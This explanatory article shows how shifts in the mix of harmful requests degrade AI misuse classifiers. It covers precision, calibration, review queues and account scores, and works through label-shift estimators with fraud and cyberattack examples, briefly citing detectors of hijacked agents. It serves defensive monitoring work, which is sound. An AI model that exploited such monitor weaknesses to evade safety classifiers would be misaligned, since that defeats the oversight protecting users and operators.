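# Label-shift correction for misuse classifiers when the mix of harmful requests changes

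## What goes wrong in a misuse classifier when the mix of requests changes?

A misuse classifier estimates the probability that a request to an AI system, or the system's response, is harmful. AI companies run them on live traffic to block requests, choose conversations for human review and find accounts to ban. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes several running at once, each a version of the company's Claude model that looks for one type of violation. Classifiers that are themselves language models are also called guard models.

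Developers fit a misuse classifier to a sample of past traffic, which contains a particular mix of benign requests, fraud and cyberattacks. After deployment, that mix changes, for example when a fraud ring discovers the service or loses interest in it. The classifier's scores then no longer match how likely a request is to belong to each category.

Label-shift correction is a family of statistical methods that estimate the new mix of requests from unlabelled traffic and adjust the classifier's scores to match, without retraining. They assume that only the share of each category has changed, so fraud requests may become more or less common but still look like last year's. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (González, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2023) lists ecology and epidemiology among the fields that use closely related methods. No published study appears to have tried them on an AI misuse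 classifier whose mix of harm categories drifts, so the evidence has to come from related areas such as toxicity detection and jailbreak benchmarks.

### Scores, thresholds and errors

OpenAI's free moderation service is a public example of a misuse classifier. According to OpenAI's developer guide, it returns a score between 0 and 1 for each text in each of thirteen categories, a yes-or-no flag for each category, and one overall flag. The developer then decides whether to filter the content, send it to a reviewer, or act against the account. According to the guide, policies that rely on the scores may need recalibration over time because OpenAI keeps upgrading the underlying model.

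A misuse classifier flags every request that scores at or above a threshold and passes the rest. Its recall is the share of harmful requests it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of benign requests it flags. *CT0* (2026) is a classifier for security work. In its evaluation on adversarial prompts, lowering the threshold from 0.3 to 0.2 raised recall from 88.9% to 95.5% and the false-positive rate from 6.7% to 16.2%.

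Recall depends on harmful requests alone and the false-positive rate on benign ones alone, so neither changes when harmful requests merely become more or less common. Precision, the share of flagged requests that really are harmful, does change, because it mixes the two classes. If π is the share of harmful requests in the traffic, R the recall and F the false-positive rate, then

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F).

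Take a classifier with a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.5%, and give it 100,000 requests.

| | 1% of requests harmful | 0.1% of requests harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 1,000 | 100 |
| Harmful requests flagged | 900 | 90 |
| Benign requests flagged | 495 | about 500 |
| Precision | about 65% | about 15% |

Although the classifier hasn't changed, a reviewer who used to find real misuse in two out of three alerts now finds it in fewer than one in six. The number of flags is also a misleading guide to how far misuse has fallen. Flags drop by 58%, from 1,395 to about 590, while actual misuse drops by 90%.

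When attacks become rarer, a defence has to wrongly interrupt a much smaller share of benign interactions to recover its precision. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) describes a hypothetical defence that stops 90% of attacks and wrongly interrupts 1% of benign interactions. Its precision is 47.6% when 1% of interactions are attacks. When only 0.1% are attacks, it has to cut its rate of wrongful interruptions tenfold, to 0.1%, to get back to 47.4%.

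The usual headline measure for classifiers is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful example scores above a randomly chosen benign one, so it does not depend on the mix of the two. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) tested detectors that look for AI agents obeying instructions planted by an attacker. One had an AUROC of 0.879, but when attacks made up 2% of sessions its precision was 0.076, or about twelve false alerts for each true one. The paper also audited eleven published evaluations. Attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of their mixed test sets, and no evaluation varied that share.

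Precision measured on a benchmark is therefore a poor guide to precision on real traffic. The *CT0* test had 2,000 harmful requests and only 210 benign ones, which puts precision at the 0.3 threshold around 99%. The same error rates on traffic with 1% harmful requests would give about 12%. Actual precision would probably be somewhat higher, since the benign requests in that test were adversarial and ordinary traffic is easier. Comparisons between categories need similar caution. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) gives the area under the precision-recall curve for each category, from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content. That measure depends on how common each category was in the test data, so differences in frequency may explain some of the gap.

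### What happens to the scores themselves

A classifier is calibrated when its scores match how often requests are harmful, so that 30% of the requests scoring 0.3 are harmful. Suppose that was true when 1% of traffic was harmful, and the harmful share then falls to 0.1%. Of every hundred requests that scored 0.3 before the change, thirty were harmful and seventy benign. Harmful requests are now a tenth as common and benign ones about as common as before, so that score now includes three harmful requests for every seventy benign ones, which is about a 4% chance of harm.

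Better training would not have prevented this. González and colleagues point out that calibration is always relative to a particular sample, and that a classifier cannot in general be well calibrated for two samples with different class shares.

The arithmetic assumed that the distribution of scores within each class stays the same. Whether that is reasonable depends on the kind of change that has occurred. The joint distribution p(x, y) describes how often each request x occurs with each label y. It can be factored as p(y) p(x|y), the class shares times the distribution of requests within each class, or as p(x) p(y|x), the distribution of all requests times the probability of each label given the request.

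In label shift, the proportion of harmful requests, p(y), changes, but the distribution of requests within each class, p(x|y), stays fixed. For example, security testers and attackers may use the same words to request a script that scans a network for open ports. If attackers become rarer and nothing else changes, that text is less likely to come from an attacker, so p(y|x) changes even though neither group asks for anything new. Other names for label shift include prior probability shift and target shift.

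Under covariate shift, p(x) changes while p(y|x) stays fixed. For example, an operator might launch a coding product and see port-scanning questions double, while any given question is as likely to be malicious as before. Scores that were calibrated request by request remain correct in this case, at least where the classifier had enough training data, and a label-shift correction would make them worse.

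Concept shift is a change in what counts as harmful. For example, an operator might rewrite its usage policy to prohibit a kind of political persuasion it used to allow. Both p(y|x) and p(x|y) then change, but p(x) may not. If p(x) stays the same, no amount of unlabelled traffic can reveal the shift.

Real traffic may not fit just one of these types of shift. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) suggests that label shift and covariate shift are popular because they are intuitive and easy to compute with, but critics have objected that neither is enough on its own for common tasks. Label shift assumes that p(x|y) never changes, which González et al. say is difficult to achieve or verify in practice.

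### When calibration matters

Operators who set the threshold by false-positive rate can ignore most of this. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) studies a deployment where the operator picks the threshold that flags 1% of benign prompts. This requires a sample of benign prompts and their scores. The threshold doesn't depend on the share of harmful requests, and the scores need not be probabilities.

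Anthropic does something close to this. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) set thresholds for several of their classifiers so that 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, would trigger them. Their final system flagged 0.05% of production traffic. Both rates are for all traffic, but when harm is rare they are close to the rates for benign traffic alone.

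A low flag rate doesn't determine precision, though. At 50 flags per 100,000 requests and an assumed recall of 90%, precision is 18% if ten of those requests are harmful and 1.8% if only one is. Precision also depends on the mix of benign requests. In experiments by Abbasi and colleagues, changing the share of hard negatives (harmless sessions that are difficult to tell from attacks) moved precision between 0.039 and 0.117 at a 2% attack rate.

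Pooled recall also changes with the mix of harmful requests. Suppose a classifier catches 95% of fraud requests and 60% of cyberattack requests. If fraud makes up 80% of the harmful traffic and cyberattacks the other 20%, pooled recall is 88%. If those proportions swap, it falls to 67%, even though the threshold and the false-positive rate haven't changed.

Calibration becomes essential once the operator uses a score as a probability, most plainly when a decision depends on how bad each kind of error is. If letting a harmful request through is 19 times as bad as blocking a benign one, the best policy is to block whenever the probability of harm exceeds 5%. The survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021) and *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) both count it as one of the main benefits of calibrated scores that the operator knows where to move the threshold when the severity of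 errors or the class shares change. If the scores still reflect the old mix of requests, this policy can block requests that should pass. For example, it would block a request that scores 0.3 even if the true probability of harm has fallen to 4%.

A change in the mix of requests can also put a review queue in the wrong order. *Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs* (2025) models content moderation as a queue designed to limit predicted policy-violating views, which are the probability of a violation times the number of views. It assumes the probability is well calibrated. Suppose one post has a score of 0.9 and 100 expected views, and another has a score of 0.1 and 1,000 expected views. The queue puts the second post first because it has 100 predicted violating views and the first has 90. After a tenfold drop in violations, the correct probabilities are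 about 0.47 and 0.011, so the first post should come first, with 47 predicted violating views to the second's 11. The uncorrected scores give the wrong order because they are too high by different factors.

Errors also add up across an account's requests. If 200 requests each score 0.02, the expected number of violations is four, but if the true probability is 0.002, it should be 0.4. Operators do combine evidence at the account level. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) describes Anthropic's risk score for accounts involved in cyber misuse, which is based partly on the company's safety classifiers.

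Finally, a change in the mix of requests makes the classifier's average score an unreliable way to track misuse over time. The average equals the share of harmful requests only while the scores are calibrated for current traffic, and a change in that share, which is what the operator wants to detect, breaks the calibration.

### Do operators' own figures show the mix moving?

The number of accounts Anthropic bans has changed sharply from one half-year to the next. It fell from 1.1 million in the second half of 2024 to 690,000 in the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2025), then rose to 1.45 million in the second half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2026). For the first half of 2026, Anthropic reported 11.4 million, nearly eight times as many as in the previous half-year.

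These counts don't show that misuse grew eightfold, because they aren't adjusted for the number of users and the stated grounds for a ban have widened. In the report for early 2025, the grounds were violations of the Usage Policy. From the next report on, they also included breaches of the consumer and commercial terms and of the policy on supported regions. A user in an unsupported region is not necessarily doing any harm.

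Banned users appealed at about the same rate in the last two periods, roughly 3.5 appeals per hundred bans, but the share of appeals that succeeded rose from about 3% to about 11%. If misuse had become more common and the detector had not changed, precision would have risen and the share of appeals that succeeded should, if anything, have fallen. Looser detection or new grounds for bans fit these numbers better. This evidence is only suggestive, since few users appeal and Anthropic may have changed how it handles appeals.

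Child sexual abuse material is the only harm category with figures from two large operators, both of which send reports to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC). Anthropic reported 613 pieces of content in the first half of 2025 and 5,005 in the second. For the first half of 2026 it counted reports instead of pieces of content, and there were 15,079. In early 2025 Anthropic described only hash matching, which compares an uploaded image with a database of known material. By 2026 a classifier for previously unknown images accounted for 2,018 of the reports, and it is unknown how many such images were missed before.

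OpenAI made 75,027 reports in the first half of 2025 and, according to its *Trust & transparency* page, 126,597 in the first half of 2026, an increase of 69%. One user or one image can lead to several reports. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*, which covers its European moderation data, cautions that changes to products, policies or measurement methods may cause variation over time. Laws also affect the number of reports, and NCMEC's *The work never stops* attributes a large change in reports of child sex trafficking directly to the REPORT Act, a US statute on reporting.

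Guru and colleagues give the most detailed account of change within a harm category. They studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. The share they rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second. Requests related to phishing and developing attack tools became less common, while account discovery and automated data theft, which attackers do once inside a network, became more common. The sample includes only accounts that Anthropic caught and had enough detail to analyse, and Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise. If the change is real, it conflicts with the label-shift assumption, because the kinds of requests within the "cyberattack" category have changed as well as their number.

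Social media companies ran into the same ambiguity earlier. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2024) note in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* that when takedowns of hate speech go up, the cause could be more hate speech, more moderation or a new policy. In the notation above, a classifier produces about N(πR + (1 − π)F) flags on N requests. Suppose the flags in the worked example double, from 1,395 to 2,790 per 100,000 requests. The harmful share may have risen from 1% to 2.6%, or the false-positive rate may have risen from 0.5% to 1.9% with no new misuse, and we can't tell which from the count alone.

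Facebook avoids this problem for its own posts by having people label a sample of what users see, which measures π directly. An operator without such labels has to get R and F from another source and assume that neither has changed since. The operator can then calculate π from the flag count with simple algebra, which is where label-shift methods start.

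## How do label-shift methods estimate the new mix and correct the scores?

For a classifier that only flags or passes requests, the algebra takes one line. If f is the share of all traffic that it flags, R its recall and F its false-positive rate, the harmful share is

π = (f − F) / (R − F).

*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) traces this kind of estimate to a 1966 epidemiology paper that compared a screening test with a reference test.

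Label-shift methods do the same for any number of classes, then use the estimated mix to correct every score. Correcting the scores is easier than estimating the mix, and one of the estimators uses the correction as a step.

### Correcting a score when the new mix is known

The source period is the period the classifier's training data comes from, and the target period is the later period in which the classifier runs. We write p for probabilities in the source period and q for probabilities in the target period. The prior of a class y is its share of all traffic, written p(y) in the source period and q(y) in the target period.

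Bayes' rule gives the probability of a class for a given request in each period:

p(y|x) = p(x|y) p(y) / p(x)

q(y|x) = q(x|y) q(y) / q(x).

Under label shift, q(x|y) equals p(x|y), so that term cancels when we divide the lower equation by the upper one:

q(y|x) = p(y|x) × q(y)/p(y) × p(x)/q(x).

Nobody knows the last factor, but for a given request it is the same for every class, and the corrected scores have to add up to one. That is enough to fix it. If w(y) is the ratio q(y)/p(y), the correction is

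q(y|x) = w(y) p(y|x) / Σⱼ w(j) p(j|x),

where the sum runs over all classes. In words, multiply each class score by the new prior over the old prior, then divide by the total. The formula was no novelty even in 2002, when Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, called it well known. It does take the original scores at face value as source-period probabilities, so it needs calibrated inputs.

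In the earlier example, where misuse falls tenfold, the weights are 0.1 for harmful requests and about 1.009 for benign ones, which again lowers a score of 0.3 to about 0.04.

With only two classes, the correction never changes the order of the scores, so an operator could keep the old scores and move the threshold instead. Blocking any request with more than a 5% chance of harm would then mean blocking those with an old score above about 0.35. With three or more classes, no single threshold on the old harm score gives the same decisions as the correction, because each harm category has its own weight.

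### Estimating the new mix from predicted classes

The correction needs the new priors, but the target traffic has no labels. The operator can still count how often the classifier predicts each class. Lipton and colleagues' black box shift estimation (BBSE) infers the new priors from those counts.

Let ŷ be the predicted class. By the law of total probability, the share of target traffic that the classifier assigns to class i is

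q(ŷ = i) = Σⱼ q(ŷ = i | y = j) q(y = j).

The prediction depends only on the request, so if fraud requests have the same distribution as before, an unchanged classifier will mislabel them at the same rates. The operator can therefore replace q(ŷ = i | y = j) with p(ŷ = i | y = j), which they can estimate from labelled source data. These rates form the confusion matrix, which shows how often requests from each true class receive each predicted class. With k classes, this gives k linear equations in k unknown priors, which the operator can solve by inverting the matrix.

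Lipton and colleagues give three conditions for this to work:

1. The class-conditional densities p(x|y) stay fixed. This is the label-shift assumption itself, and without it the old confusion matrix doesn't carry over.
2. Every class in the target traffic also occurred in the source data. If attackers turn up with a kind of harm that nobody had labelled, the matrix has no row for it, and BBSE spreads those requests over the known classes according to whatever predictions they happen to trigger.
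3. The confusion matrix is invertible, meaning that no class's row is a weighted combination of the other rows. If a classifier gave the same predictions at the same rates to fraud and to cyberattacks, the counts could reveal at most their combined share.

An operator can check whether the matrix is invertible using only source data. If it isn't, Lipton and colleagues suggest merging the classes that the classifier can't tell apart, or building the matrix from the classifier's probabilities instead of its single best guesses. The second condition is harder to relax. *Semiparametric Learning from Open-Set Label Shift Data* (2025) offers an estimator for traffic that contains an unseen class, but its guarantees depend on an assumed statistical model of the data.

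If its assumptions hold, BBSE converges on the right mix as the samples grow, even when the classifier is biased, badly calibrated or often wrong. However, its error bound gets worse as the classifier's confusion matrix gets closer to being non-invertible.

### A worked example with fraud and cyberattacks

Suppose a misuse classifier labels each request as benign, fraud or cyberattack. It detects fraud well but mislabels 40% of cyberattacks as benign.

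| True class | Predicted benign | Predicted fraud | Predicted cyberattack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 0.995 | 0.003 | 0.002 |
| Fraud | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Cyberattack | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

In the source period 99% of requests are benign, 0.8% are fraud and 0.2% are cyberattacks. Then the two harm categories swap places, so that fraud makes up 0.2% and cyberattacks 0.8%. In the new traffic the classifier predicts fraud for

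0.99 × 0.003 + 0.002 × 0.90 + 0.008 × 0.10 = 0.557%

of requests, down from 1.037%. By the same sum it predicts cyberattacks for 0.608%, up from 0.338%. Taken at face value, these counts say that fraud has almost halved and cyberattacks have not quite doubled. Actual fraud has fallen by three-quarters and actual cyberattacks have quadrupled.

BBSE recovers the true figures. Let a be the unknown share of fraud and c the unknown share of cyberattacks, so that the benign share is 1 − a − c. Substituting that into the equations for predicted fraud and predicted cyberattacks, and moving the constants to the right, gives

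0.897a + 0.097c = 0.00257

0.048a + 0.498c = 0.00408.

The solution, a = 0.002 and c = 0.008, gives the new mix. Dividing each class's new share by its old share gives weights of 0.99/0.99 = 1 for benign requests, 0.002/0.008 = 0.25 for fraud and 0.008/0.002 = 4 for cyberattacks.

Now take a request that the classifier scored 0.70 benign, 0.05 fraud and 0.25 cyberattack, for a 0.30 chance of harm in total.

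| | Benign | Fraud | Cyberattack | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original score | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Weight | 1 | 0.25 | 4 | |
| Score × weight | 0.70 | 0.0125 | 1.00 | 1.7125 |
| Corrected score | 0.409 | 0.007 | 0.584 | 1 |

The request's probability of harm rises from 0.30 to about 0.59, so it is now more likely than not to be an attack, even though its text is the same.

The example used exact rates, but real counts are noisy, so inversion can return impossible shares. If fraud had disappeared while cyberattacks stood at 0.8%, the classifier would still wrongly label about 0.38% of requests as fraud. Any sample with a slightly lower rate of fraud predictions would give a negative share of fraud. Lipton and colleagues deal with this by setting negative weights to zero.

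### The EM correction

Saerens and colleagues proposed a different way to find the new mix, which never builds a confusion matrix. It is an instance of expectation-maximisation (EM), a general technique for fitting a model when part of the data, here the labels, is missing. It goes as follows:

1. Take the source mix as the first guess at the new mix.
2. Correct the scores of every request in the target traffic with the formula above, using the current guess.
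3. Average the corrected scores for each class over all requests. These averages are the next guess.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the guess stops changing.

The procedure produces the corrected scores along with the estimated mix. It works because the average of calibrated scores for a class equals that class's share of the traffic. If the current guess for the share of cyberattacks is too low, the traffic contains more attack-like requests than expected under that guess, so the average corrected score is higher than the guess.

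The fraud example shows this even if the operator keeps only the predicted classes. In the source period, 58.6% of the requests that the classifier labeled as cyberattacks were benign, 11.8% were fraud and 29.6% were cyberattacks. Each request gets the source-period probabilities for its predicted class, and the estimate starts at 0.8% fraud and 0.2% cyberattacks. After the first round, the estimate is 0.50% fraud and 0.27% cyberattacks, and after the second it is 0.39% and 0.36%. Within a few dozen rounds it settles at 0.2% and 0.8%, which matches the BBSE estimate.

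What EM maximises is the likelihood of the target traffic. Leaving out a constant, its logarithm is

Σₖ log Σᵧ w(y) p(y|xₖ),

with one term for each request xₖ. Saerens and colleagues warned that the procedure might get stuck at a local maximum, though they never saw it happen. Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, removed the worry by proving that this function is concave, so that any maximum EM reaches is the global one.

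Researchers disagree about how to estimate the source priors, which are in the denominator of the weights. The operator can either count labels in held-out source data or average the classifier's scores on it. Alexandari and colleagues recommend averaging. They show that if the scores are biased, it is the only choice under which EM returns the original mix when nothing has shifted. When they counted labels and the calibration left biases uncorrected, EM did poorly and sometimes made results worse. But Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2026), in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*, found that counting labels gave EM the lower error on two of the same image datasets. An operator would have to try both on held-out data.

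### The original experiments

Saerens and colleagues first tested EM on Ringnorm, an artificial dataset with two classes and 20 numerical features. They trained a small neural network on 500 cases of each class, then applied it to test sets of 1,000 cases in which the share of one class ranged from 10% to 90%. They repeated this ten times. They compared EM with the confusion-matrix method, then the standard procedure, which BBSE later revived.

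| True share | EM estimate | Confusion-matrix estimate | Accuracy, uncorrected | Accuracy after EM | Accuracy with true priors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14.7% | 18.1% | 90.1% | 93.6% | 94.0% |
| 20% | 21.4% | 24.2% | 90.3% | 91.9% | 92.2% |
| 50% | 49.2% | 49.0% | 87.0% | 86.9% | 87.0% |
| 80% | 77.3% | 73.9% | 89.5% | 90.7% | 91.0% |
| 90% | 85.6% | 80.9% | 88.5% | 91.6% | 92.0% |

EM's estimates were closer to the true share at both ends of the range, and the corrected classifier was nearly as accurate as one given the true share. Both methods erred towards the 50% share in the training data. When the true share was 10%, EM overestimated it by almost half. This hardly affected accuracy, but it would mislead an operator who wanted to know how much misuse there was.

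The correction slightly reduced accuracy when the mix had not changed. Saerens and colleagues therefore suggest first using a likelihood-ratio test to check whether the new priors fit the traffic significantly better than the old ones. On Ringnorm, the test detected every real change in all ten repetitions and gave no false alarms.

They also tried three small medical datasets, training on equal numbers from each class and testing on data where one class made up 20%. EM estimated that share at 24.8% for diabetes, 18.0% for breast cancer and 24.6% for liver disorders. The confusion-matrix method gave 31.3%, 26.2% and 21.5%. The EM correction raised accuracy from 67.4% to 76.3% on diabetes and from 68.0% to 75.7% on liver disorders, but only from 91.3% to 92.0% on breast cancer, where the network was already accurate.

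Lipton and colleagues applied the confusion-matrix method, which they call black box shift estimation (BBSE), to modern neural networks. They tested it on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. On MNIST they compared it with kernel mean matching, which compares the distributions of the images instead of the predictions. BBSE's error fell faster as the samples grew, and the kernel mean matching code could not handle more than about 8,000 examples. BBSE works with only as many numbers as there are classes, however large the inputs are, which matters for a misuse classifier because its inputs are long texts.

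Lipton and colleagues corrected the classifier by retraining it, giving each training example the weight of its class. Alexandari and colleagues advise against this for deep networks, where reweighted training works less well than expected. They use the correction formula instead, which for a guard model also takes far less compute than retraining.

All of these experiments, and the ones below, create the new mix by resampling labelled data, so the distribution of examples within each class stays the same by construction. The results show how well the methods estimate a mix when the label-shift assumption is true, but they don't measure how often it is true.

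### What regularisation adds

Inverting an estimated matrix can go badly wrong if two rows are nearly alike, because a small sampling error in either row then causes a large error in the estimated mix. In *Regularized Learning for Domain Adaptation under Label Shifts*, Azizzadenesheli, Yang and colleagues (2019) proposed RLLS, a more cautious version of BBSE. It adds two safeguards, both of which pull the estimate towards no change in the mix.

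RLLS works with the size of the shift, θ = w − 1, which is zero for every class when the mix stays the same. Instead of solving the confusion-matrix equations exactly, it looks for the θ that makes

‖Cθ − b‖ + Δ‖θ‖

as small as possible. Here C is the confusion matrix, written with the joint probability of each predicted and true class, and b is the difference between the new and old rates of each prediction. The left-hand term measures how badly a proposed shift fits the observed predictions. The other term is a penalty on large shifts, and Δ reflects how uncertain the confusion matrix is. A shift then has to earn its place by explaining the data better.

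The other safeguard is to apply only part of the estimated shift, by setting w = 1 + λθ with λ between 0 and 1. In the fraud example, λ = 0.5 would change the weights from 0.25 and 4 to 0.625 and 2.5, and the request that scored 0.30 would rise to 0.48 instead of 0.59. When the shift is real, this understates it. If cyberattacks had risen to four times their old level, the correction would treat them as only 2.5 times that level.

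The best amount of correction depends on how much target data is available. On MNIST, with 1,000 source examples, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues got the best accuracy without correction when they had only a handful of target examples. Partial correction was best between about 10 and 500, and full correction above 1,000. Their weights were more accurate than BBSE's, especially when the shift was large, but they also report that a classifier without reweighting beat both methods in some cases. *RLSbench* (2023), a benchmark for shifts that only roughly fit the label-shift assumption, uses RLLS by default to estimate the new mix.

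### Why EM usually beats BBSE

Alexandari and colleagues compared all three methods on CIFAR-10. They simulated shifts, as is common, by drawing the new class shares at random from a Dirichlet distribution. The distribution's parameter α controls how uneven the shares are. At α = 0.1, a few of the ten classes make up nearly all the data, and at α = 10 the classes are close to equal. With α = 0.1, 8,000 examples and recalibrated scores, the typical squared error in the weights was 0.00022 for EM, 0.00093 for RLLS and 0.00104 for BBSE. With raw scores, the ranking reversed and EM came last.

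*A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (Garg, Wu and colleagues, 2020) explains where EM's advantage comes from. Every method in this family summarizes each request in some way, then uses the summary's distribution within each class to find the mix of classes that reproduces its distribution in the new traffic. *Class Probability Matching Using Kernel Methods for Label Shift Adaptation* (Wen, Betken and Hang, 2023) describes the new traffic as a weighted sum of the class distributions, with weights that are unique as long as those distributions are linearly independent.

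BBSE reduces each request to its predicted class, while EM keeps the full set of scores. A request that scores 0.51 for fraud and one that scores 0.99 therefore count the same in BBSE but not in EM. In experiments by Garg and colleagues, EM's squared error was between two and ten times lower than BBSE's, depending on the size of the shift. When they gave EM scores that contained no more information than the confusion matrix, it performed about as well as BBSE. This suggests that EM's advantage comes from the extra detail in the scores, and that the likelihood calculation contributes little.

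The better method therefore depends on the classifier. BBSE needs only the classifier's predictions and a decent confusion matrix. EM estimates the new mix more precisely from the same traffic, but it relies on calibrated scores.

### Newer estimators

Zhang and colleagues tried to reduce that reliance with LEIP (label shift estimation with incremental prior update), which makes one pass through the traffic instead of repeating until the estimate settles. It first counts the predicted classes of the requests with the highest top scores to get a provisional mix. It then takes the remaining requests one at a time, starting with the most confident. It corrects each request's scores with the current mix, adds the highest-scoring class to the count, and updates the mix before the next request. After the last request, it corrects all the scores with the final mix and counts the highest-scoring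 classes again. Each step counts only the highest-scoring class, so the exact size of the scores matters less than it does for EM.

They tested LEIP on CIFAR-10 and MNIST. The table shows the mean squared error in the weights on CIFAR-10, in thousandths. These results use 2,500 held-out source examples and the calibration that Alexandari and colleagues recommend.

| Shift | RLLS | EM | LEIP |
|---|---|---|---|
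| Severe (α = 0.1) | 4.66 | 3.16 | 2.07 |
| Moderate (α = 1) | 1.47 | 1.23 | 0.57 |
| Mild (α = 10) | 1.38 | 1.15 | 0.33 |

LEIP also had the lowest error on MNIST after this calibration, though under severe shift its error was only slightly lower than EM's. Like EM, LEIP performed poorly with uncalibrated scores, where its error under severe shift on CIFAR-10 was 12.62, compared with 14.06 for EM and 5.27 for RLLS.

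LEIP would probably not do as well on misuse traffic. The size of the confident group depends on the classifier's lowest recall for any class, which is 50% in the fraud example, so LEIP would start from the more confident half of all requests. When 99% of traffic is benign, that half could easily contain no predicted fraud or cyberattacks. The provisional share of both would then be zero, and because the correction multiplies each score by that share, no later request could count as harmful. The tests could not have revealed this problem because CIFAR-10 has ten classes of equal size.

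Zhang and colleagues also report that, whichever estimator supplies the weights, the correction slightly raised overall accuracy under severe shift but significantly lowered average recall across classes. When a class becomes rare, the correction lowers its scores, so it is the highest-scoring class for fewer of its members. The rare classes in a misuse classifier are the harmful ones, so an operator who acts on the highest-scoring class would miss more harmful requests after the correction, even if every corrected probability were right. The operator can avoid this by acting on the probability of harm, with a threshold that reflects how bad each kind of error is.

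Other methods use the full scores, as EM does, but don't treat them as probabilities. They use labelled source data to estimate a smooth density of the scores within each class, then find the mix of those densities that best fits the new traffic. *Geometry-Aware Bayesian Quantification via Compositional Data Analysis* (Moreo, González and del Coz, 2026) refines this approach. A request's scores always add up to one, but standard smoothing doesn't account for this and assigns some probability to impossible combinations. The problem is worst when one class scores close to 1, as in most outputs of confident classifiers. Moreo and colleagues instead move all scores slightly towards equality, which keeps the logarithms of their ratios stable, and then smooth those logarithms.

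The comparison covered six methods on 42 datasets of tables, texts and images. Each figure is a method's average rank by error in the estimated shares, so a method that always had the smallest error would have a rank of 1.

| Method | All datasets | Text only |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging the uncorrected scores | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| Counting the uncorrected predictions | 4.6 | 4.9 |
| BBSE | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| EM | 2.5 | 2.3 |
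| Density matching, standard smoothing | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| Density matching, new smoothing | 1.9 | 1.9 |

The new method did better than both EM and standard smoothing, but only its lead over EM was statistically significant. On text, the data most like a misuse classifier's, the two kinds of smoothing tied. BBSE ranked only a little above plain counting. The uncorrected average score, which some operators might be tempted to track as a measure of misuse, ranked last.

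Moreo and colleagues also produce an interval around each estimated share, so an operator can judge how far to trust the estimate. The intervals were meant to contain all the true shares at once in 95% of trials, but even after tuning, the new method missed that target by 12.9 percentage points on average.

The text datasets in this comparison were tweets labelled by sentiment and the LeQua benchmarks, a public test suite for estimating class shares. The comparison drew its class mixes evenly from all possible mixes, so a single class rarely made up 99% of the data, the share that benign requests have in the fraud example. Hardly any work in this field covers content moderation. As late as October 2025, *Quantifying Feature Importance for Online Content Moderation* stated that nobody had yet discussed applying these estimators to monitoring online content.

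## Is one harmful label enough, or must each category be estimated?

An operator who only wants to block or pass requests can treat everything harmful as one class if every harm category grows or shrinks by the same factor. The only unknown is then the harmful share of traffic, which takes one line of algebra to find. If the categories change by different factors, this method usually fails, even when label shift holds perfectly for each category.

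### The harmful class is a mixture

Suppose fraud and cyberattacks are the only harm categories. The distribution of harmful requests is then a weighted sum of the two category distributions:

p(x|harmful) = s p(x|fraud) + (1 − s) p(x|cyberattack),

where s is the share of harmful requests that are fraud. With more categories the sum has more terms, each weighted by that category's share of all harm.

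In the earlier example, s falls from 0.8 to 0.2. Fraud and cyberattack requests each look the same as before, but most harmful requests used to be fraud and most are now cyberattacks. Label shift for the binary label requires p(x|harmful) to stay fixed, which would happen here only if s stayed the same or fraud and cyberattack requests looked alike.

The overall harmful share is 1% before and after, so this can happen even when the binary mix does not change. *No Subclass Left Behind* (2020), a paper on classifiers that do badly on unlabelled subclasses, points out that subclass proportions may change between training and evaluation even when the overall class shares do not.

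### What a binary correction does to the example

When fraud and cyberattacks swap places, pooled recall falls from 88% to 67%, as in the earlier example, while the false-positive rate stays at 0.5%. The classifier then flags

0.99 × 0.005 + 0.01 × 0.67 = 1.165%

of the new traffic. An operator with a binary label still believes that recall is 88%, and so estimates the harmful share as

(0.01165 − 0.005) / (0.88 − 0.005) = 0.76%.

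The true figure is 1%. In general, if recall changes from R to R′ and the false-positive rate F stays the same, the estimate equals the true share times (R′ − F)/(R − F). More traffic doesn't remove this error, which comes from the assumed recall rather than the count.

The raw counts are misleading in the same direction. Per 100,000 requests, flags fall from 1,375 to 1,165, while the harmful requests that the classifier misses rise from 120 to 330. *DriftGuard* (2026), a system for moderating toxic content, is motivated by a related problem: drift monitors often treat drift as a property of the whole input or prediction distribution, but moderators need to know whether it affects the harmful or high-risk parts.

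The errors in individual scores are worse. The binary correction gives harmful requests a weight of 0.76 and benign ones a weight of about 1.002, so it lowers every score of 0.30 to about 0.25. The correct value, however, depends on which harm the classifier assigned that score to.

| Original scores | Total harm score | After binary correction | Correct value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 fraud, 0.25 cyberattack | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.59 |
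| 0.25 fraud, 0.05 cyberattack | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| 0.30 fraud, 0 cyberattack | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.10 |

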